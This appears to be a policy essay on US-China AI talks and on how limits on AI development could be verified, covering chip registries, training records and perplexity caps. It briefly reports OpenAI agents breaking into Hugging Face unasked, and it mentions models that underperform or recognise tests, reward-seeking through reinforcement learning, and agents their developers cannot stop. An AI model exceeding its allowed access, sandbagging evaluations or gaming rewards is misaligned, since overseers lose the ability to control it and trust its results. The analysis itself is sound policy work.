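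American analysts disagreed about what the dialogue should achieve. McGuire wanted agreements that would restrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American development. Paul Triolo proposed a crisis-management system with red lines on matters such as cyberattacks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander considered both ideas too ambitious. They wanted only an exchange between technical experts, and they wanted neither country to make its precautions depend on the other's.

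On September 20, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua reported only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI." Bessent and He also lead their countries' trade talks, so they were better matched than the delegations in Geneva, but neither is a technical expert.

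### The incident channel

On September 24, before his talks with Xi at the White House, Trump said he expected no moves toward AI guardrails (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But by the end of Xi's visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's list of results and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describe both commitments in nearly the same words. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

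The two sides differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence," or SI, while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. China's Foreign Ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's term (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)). Both governments apparently mean AI in general, so they can use the channel before AI becomes far more capable than humans.

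Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other.

The definition matters because governments will be reluctant to report some incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company, without anyone asking them to. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would have a strong reason to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But the warning would reveal that an American developer had lost control of its agents and show what they could do. Beijing might not believe Washington either, since a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it.

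The White House has also limited the dialogue's scope. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On November 12, nearly seven weeks after the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development.

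### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, for about an hour. Afterward Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

The next day Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions." The first rule would cover a warship's automatic guns, which shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react, but the second would probably allow them. "Involved" is weaker than the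 "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons, because it could describe an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

According to Xinhua's report of the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks. The report records no reply from Trump on the subject, and it mentions neither guardrails nor a military agreement.

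| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: dialogue | "SI Dialogue," next exchange "by November 2026" | "AI Dialogue," next exchange "in November 2026" |
| September: channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| November: guardrails | Trump says both leaders favor a minimum, which they did not define | No mention |
| November: military AI | Bessent says both leaders agreed that humans must be involved | No mention; Xi calls for AI to stay under human control |

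The differences over September are mostly about wording. The two most important results reported from Shenzhen are known only from interviews with American officials. Xi may well have agreed to both, since they fit his public statements, but China has made no detailed promise that anyone could hold it to.

A third possible result, which bears directly on risk assessment, is an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he expected the two countries to do this (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither Xinhua's report of the meeting nor AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview mentions such an exchange, so it remains an American expectation. It is also unclear whether officials held the separate session of the dialogue planned for November.

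An exchange like this could be worth more than the vaguer promises. In the game-theory models, the government that worries less about losing control of AI can force the other to race. If officials understood each other's tests, they would be more likely to believe the results, and their estimates of the danger might move closer together. China might gain more from the exchange than the United States, because Chinese testers cannot download and examine the leading American models the way American testers can with China's open models.

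On the day he met Xi, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, and that he would not allow it (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). His position does not strictly contradict his support for minimum guardrails, because two governments can agree on those without giving an international body any power. But it does conflict with China's proposals for global governance, which leaves direct talks between the two countries as the only format both accept.

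Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is mostly trade, including unfinished tariff cuts and a truce that expires on January 10. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new agreement on AI would probably come from the presidents' own meeting.

### What the agreements leave out

These agreements do not limit AI development. A developer in either country could train a model of any size and release it untested without its government breaking a promise to the other. The agreements also include no verification, so each government has to trust the other to comply, even on nuclear weapons.

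None of the announced AI agreements covers chip controls either, although China objected to the controls in Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping chip controls separate from talks on AI risk, and so does McGuire, who wants tighter controls. Their advice makes sense for an exchange between technical experts, which is more likely to survive if it doesn't depend on the outcome of a trade dispute.

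It makes less sense for the limits on Chinese AI that McGuire hopes to negotiate. China has little reason to accept limits that preserve the American lead, and access to chips is one of the few things Washington could offer in return. MacCarthy and Schonander avoid this difficulty because they don't ask China to accept limits. They also explicitly oppose trading better chips for Chinese restrictions on open models.

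### Cooperation without trust

The talks advanced while the United States was tightening its controls. Days after the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips, Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had not previously done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In the same interview in which he praised the military agreement, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

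The agreements between Washington and Beijing are good evidence that some cooperation is possible despite distrust. Fear seems to have helped, since the talks revived after Mythos showed both governments what an AI model could do to their networks.

However, neither government has given up a chip, a training run or a weapon it was known to want under these agreements. In Jervis's terms, an incident channel resembles a purely defensive weapon, because it makes one country safer without threatening the other. A frightened government would agree to one, but so would a government that wanted to dominate AI while avoiding an accidental war. The talks therefore don't show which kind of rival either country faces, or whether either would accept a limit that slowed its AI development.

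### The hotline of 1963

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone." The real hotline between Washington and Moscow carried typed messages. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive, and the Soviet ambassador in Washington relied on a telegraph company's bicycle messenger to collect his urgent cables. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, and the link opened that August.

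The hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful in 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the US Navy sent planes toward the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to explain the flights so that Soviet leaders would not think the United States was joining the war. Washington and Beijing could use the AI channel in a similar way if one country's AI system caused damage in the other.

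An AI incident would be harder to report, though. The US Navy knew where its planes were going and could tell the president. A private developer would probably be the first to notice an AI incident, and its government could pass on only what the developer reported. The other government also has to take the call. China's defense minister refused one from the US defense secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

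A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for the missing definition. It listed events that each country would report to the other, including any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and any planned missile launch toward the other's territory. A similar list for AI might include the theft of a model that can attack power grids, or an agent that its developer can no longer stop.

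The two countries banned most nuclear tests in 1963, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until May 1972, almost nine years after the hotline agreement. In the meantime, the Soviet Union went from about 100 intercontinental missiles to about 1,500. The hotline made an accidental war less likely but did not slow the arms race. If AI followed the same timetable, the first limit would come in 2035, probably well after the years that Amodei considers most dangerous.

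## Could rivals verify limits on AI?

Neither country could safely accept a limit on AI development without some way to find out whether the other was cheating. Two governments may both prefer a mutual pause and still race, because each fears that the other will carry on in secret. Roussel and colleagues mention the lack of verification as a practical obstacle to a moratorium on superintelligence. How serious that obstacle is depends on what an agreement would limit. Counting a country's AI chips is easier than finding out what computations they have run, and establishing what a finished model can do is harder still.

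### Chips, compute and capability

A cap on the number of AI chips in each country would be the simplest limit to check, because inspectors would not need to know what anyone used the chips for. But it would hold back medical research as much as work on superintelligence. The two governments would also have to agree on a ratio. The United States has about three times as many AI chips as China, so it would probably want to keep that advantage and China would want parity.

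A cap on training compute would limit how many operations a developer could use to train a single model. Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53 both used this measure, setting a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, between two and three times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Such a cap would leave most chips free for other work, but inspectors would have to find out how the chips had been used.

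A cap on capability would target the danger most directly. For example, two governments might ban any model that could carry out AI research without human help. Inspectors would then need access to the model and a test that both governments trusted. Even a good test can mislead them if a model performs below its ability, either because its developer trained it to or because it has learned to recognize tests.

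### The size of a secret training run

Suppose the two countries banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and one of them tried to complete such a run in 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each chip, it would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the run needs about 45 megawatts, enough to power more than 35,000 average American homes. The chips alone would cost close to $1 billion, and the site would need its own substation and rows of cooling units, which show up in satellite photographs.

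A building like that is hard to hide, but a country could conceal its purpose by using a commercial data center that everyone already knows about. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that even someone with a lot of data about how a site uses its hardware would struggle to tell what kind of work it is doing. A developer could also divide the run among many smaller sites, as Google has done with a Gemini model. If the run were split among 32 sites with 1,000 chips each, each site would draw only about 1.4 megawatts.

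Verifying limits gets harder every year because, as Epoch AI points out, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers led by Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or close to a threefold improvement each year. If the improvement were exactly threefold, a developer could get the same result three years later with a twenty-seventh of the compute. That would take about 1,200 chips and under 2 megawatts, roughly what a large hospital uses. Faster chips would reduce the number of chips further.

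A fixed cap on compute would therefore permit much stronger models after three years than it did at first. To keep banning the same models, the two countries would have to lower the cap from 10²⁶ operations to about 3.7 × 10²⁴. Inspectors would then have to watch clusters of 1,200 chips instead of 32,000, and far more companies own clusters of the smaller size.

### Keeping track of the chips

As data centers become harder to judge from outside, an agreement depends more on knowing where the chips are. A registry could record every AI chip when it left the factory and every time it changed hands. Only a few companies manufacture these chips and their memory, so officials would have few factories to watch. But China would have to open SMIC's plants to foreigners. The registry could also list the wrong owner at the factory, such as the proxy company that obtained TSMC's dies for Huawei. And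 millions of chips, some of them smuggled, would already be in use when the registry began.

Location checks could help keep the registry accurate. A trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. It can't be in Shanghai, which is nearly four times as far. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind.

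Harack and colleagues point out that chips are finite, so each one that inspectors account for leaves fewer for secret work. But inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of China's estimated 4.6 million AI chips, because even the missing 1%, or 46,000 chips, would be more than enough for the secret run.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar difficulty. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq pursued a bomb elsewhere. In 1997 the agency's board approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accept it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews each of the agency's methods to see which might suit AI.

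### Records of training runs

A registry shows who has the chips but not what they have calculated. An early design for checking that came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. It works in three steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the model parameters in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
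3. Inspectors pick chips at random. The developer has to match each saved copy to a training record, and the two sides rerun part of the training to check that the record really produces those parameters.

A developer can give inspectors a hash of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The inspectors can't work out the file's contents from the hash, so the developer's secrets stay protected, but the developer can't later substitute a different file without the inspectors being able to tell.

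Random checks are effective because a large training run leaves traces on many chips. If the run used a fraction *f* of a country's chips, a check of *n* randomly chosen chips would miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to China's estimated 4.6 million chips.

| | Secret run today | Same result three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used | 32,000 | 1,200 |
| Power | 45 megawatts | Under 2 megawatts |
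| Share of China's chips | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Random sample for a 95% chance of catching it | About 430 chips | About 11,500 chips |

Even the larger sample is only one chip in 400. Better training methods are therefore much less of a problem for random inspection than for satellites, although the sample would have to grow with China's stock of chips. The calculation also assumes that every chip is registered and keeps an accurate record.

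That assumption is the design's main weakness. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of them without the security features the design needs. The design also does not cover small training runs or consumer graphics chips. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, they can copy it without leaving a trace.

Shavit also thought such checks could be useful in the dispute over export controls. If Washington and Beijing agreed on acceptable uses for restricted chips, and Chinese companies could prove they kept to them, the United States might relax the restrictions. China might be more interested in accepting inspections in exchange for chips than in a limit alone.

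### What exists and what still needs work

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could reliably verify rules about computing in data centers if an agreement took effect today, but that five years of serious work could make it possible. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites and that methods improve quickly. They are much less hopeful about rules for AI in weapons, because armies would not let rivals examine the weapons. With existing technology, two countries can verify a joint project to which both contribute, and they can share knowledge about AI's risks if each accepts that the other might misuse it.

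| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs, power data and spying | Where the large data centers are | Governments use these now |
| Human inspectors | How many chips a site has and who runs them | Could start fairly soon, but too intrusive and unreliable to use alone |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Software exists for some chips |
| Confidential computing | Which program a chip ran | Some leading chips have it; needs testing against attacks by governments |
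| Recorders on network cables | What data went into and out of the chips | Prototypes exist; large-scale use needs research |
| New monitoring circuits inside chips | What a chip calculated | Several years away |
| Neutral data center | Whether secret models and code follow the rules | Needs design work and an agreement to build it |

Confidential computing seals off part of a processor so that even the machine's owner can't read the data inside, and the chip can sign a statement about which program it ran. Researchers with physical access to the machines have repeatedly broken such protections, and a government under inspection would have the same access. Recorders on network cables, which don't rely on the chip, would hash all the data that passes between chips so that inspectors could later check whether the developer had given them the real files.

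Either method would supply evidence to a neutral data center that the two countries built and guarded together. The developer would send its encrypted model and training records there, and the inspecting country would send its secret tests. The computers would use the hashes to confirm that the files were genuine, run the tests, and report only whether the developer had followed the rules. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might eventually help monitor arms control agreements. An AI inspector could read a rival's code without revealing the rival's secrets, but both countries would have to trust the AI.

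Engineers have begun testing some of these parts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed*, a post from August 2026 or later by a hardware company, describes a pilot system that puts recorders on the network cables of a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats some of the calculations to check them. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers and publish whatever it finds. The tests could eventually support claims such as "these chips are only running a finished model, not training a new one." Both companies hope to supply this technology, so they have a reason to be optimistic. Their pilots are also limited to racks, while a real agreement would cover data centers with tens of thousands of chips.

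Five years from the Oxford report is 2030. Amodei expects the most important period of AI development to come within the next few years, so the best tools might arrive too late. Human inspectors and simple recorders would be less reliable but could be in place sooner. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce some of the equipment used outside the chips in as little as several months.

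### When inspectors learn too much

A country with no violations to hide may still refuse inspections, because an inspector who can tell whether a military base holds banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem explains why countries seldom limit their weapons even though arms races are expensive for everyone. For a deal to last, inspections have to reveal enough to expose cheating but not so much that they weaken the country that allows them, which is sometimes impossible.

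Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much detection a deal needs. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, a country has no reason to cheat if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret arms program succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects a program that has not yet succeeded. The program costs *k*, and the cheat gains *G* if it succeeds. *S* is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the rival can use that value to reward compliance. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

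Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 2, *k* is 0.2 and *G* is 10. The rival then has to detect cheating at least 33% of the time. If *G* doubles to 20, the required detection rate rises to 89%. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage would put *G* very high, so an agreement would need excellent inspections. But fear of losing control of AI raises *S* by making it more valuable to avoid a race. If *S* doubles to 4 while *G* stays at 20, the required detection rate falls to 39%.

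Countries have mostly limited weapons that they could monitor without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could count, and most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Inspections can reassure rivals but also make the inspected country less secure. Britain resisted general arms inspections between the wars because they might have revealed how weak its forces were. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the years before the 2003 war, although it had no banned weapons to hide, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

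A rival can at least find a 45-megawatt data center, much as it could find a battleship. A cluster of 1,200 chips is more like the weapons that countries could limit only by letting inspectors in. Rivals have usually preferred limits they can verify without inspectors, and such limits become harder to apply to AI as better training methods reduce the number of chips needed.

Inspectors could learn an AI company's methods, steal its model or see its customers' data. A list of military data centers would also help a government that planned to enforce the agreement by sabotage. Harack and colleagues suggest that armies could keep their chips in sealed containers. Inspectors would examine and closely monitor the containers without knowing where the armies later moved them. More generally, a computer that reports only "yes" or "no" could reveal far less than a human inspector. But each country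 would then have to trust the equipment, and the United States and China have already quarreled over whether equipment can be trusted.

### The dispute over back doors

On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it could resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the chip. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in advanced chips, and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

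Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and it is now part of the pending defense bill. As first written, it would have given companies six months to add location checks to the advanced chips they exported. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its security chief argued that a built-in "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers. The Chinese regulator published no evidence that the H20 had one.

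A location check can work without letting anyone read a chip's data or turn it off, but a buyer in Beijing can't easily confirm that it does nothing else. Nobody can examine the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, according to Harack and colleagues, and a later software update could add new functions. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly hidden trackers in some shipments of servers to catch smugglers. Those trackers were not part of the chips' design, but the report must have made American assurances harder to believe.

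Beijing may also have had commercial reasons for raising the alarm, since doubts about Nvidia's chips help Huawei, but its objection is still a serious one for anyone designing an agreement. Washington would be just as suspicious of a monitoring circuit designed by Huawei. Chinese officials might accept a location check that engineers from both countries built and tested, but would probably reject the same check if Congress imposed it. Separate devices on network cables have an advantage because they can use older, simpler chips that both countries could make together or take apart. Because the Chip Security Act ties location checks to the enforcement of export controls, it could help American companies learn how to verify chips but make China less willing to let them do so.

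### The call for tools to pace AI

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier," a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

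The letter had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to coordinate later, not for a slowdown now. People who disagree about whether AI is moving too fast can support that request. The signers also asked for tools that might restrict their own work, which is unusual. But the signers' companies compete mainly with one another, and tools that let American companies check each other might not satisfy Beijing.

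### Perplexity as a yardstick

Four months later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should measure progress by comparing their models' perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

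OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that their loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. This means the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Because a small change in loss accompanied a large change in ability, an agreed limit on loss would need very precise measurements.

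Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not go beyond a certain loss until they could monitor their models' behavior well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported such limits on November 30, with safeguards required before each step up.

A limit on perplexity would not go out of date as quickly as a limit on compute. If a developer found a way to train the same model with 1,200 chips instead of 32,000, it could escape a compute cap, but a perplexity cap would still cover it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. But inspectors can't measure the perplexity of a model they don't know exists, so they would still have to track chips to find secret models.

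Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal and published his own company's figures, but raised several objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that perplexity does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Because their later training differed, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, even though both have a loss of about 0.904. A cap on perplexity alone would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path." Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not intend.

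Kaplan also notes that each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't comparable to 0.76 at Anthropic. Developers could solve part of this problem with a common test that none of them had seen. They would have to measure the loss per character rather than per token, because different models divide text into different tokens. They would also need to test the finished models to cover reinforcement learning.

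A secret common test would need someone to run it, and The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier. Kaplan's post mentions evaluators working inside the companies. That might be enough for American developers, but Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a score that OpenAI calculates from code they can't see. A neutral data center could run the test for both countries without exposing the models. Until one exists, the US could check China more easily than China could check the US, because only the Americans can download their rival's leading models.

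### Who would accept the limit

An unfair limit would be unacceptable even with reliable checks. In 1946 the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to place dangerous nuclear work under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs. It wanted inspection and control in place before it disarmed, while the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first. According to research cited by Hatz, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and each benefited from stopping other countries from getting the bomb.

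China would have a similar objection to a verified limit on the speed of AI development, but a ceiling on capability would let it catch up. China therefore has more reason than Washington to accept the kind of limit OpenAI proposes. To accept it, American leaders would have to decide that losing control of AI was a greater danger than losing the lead.
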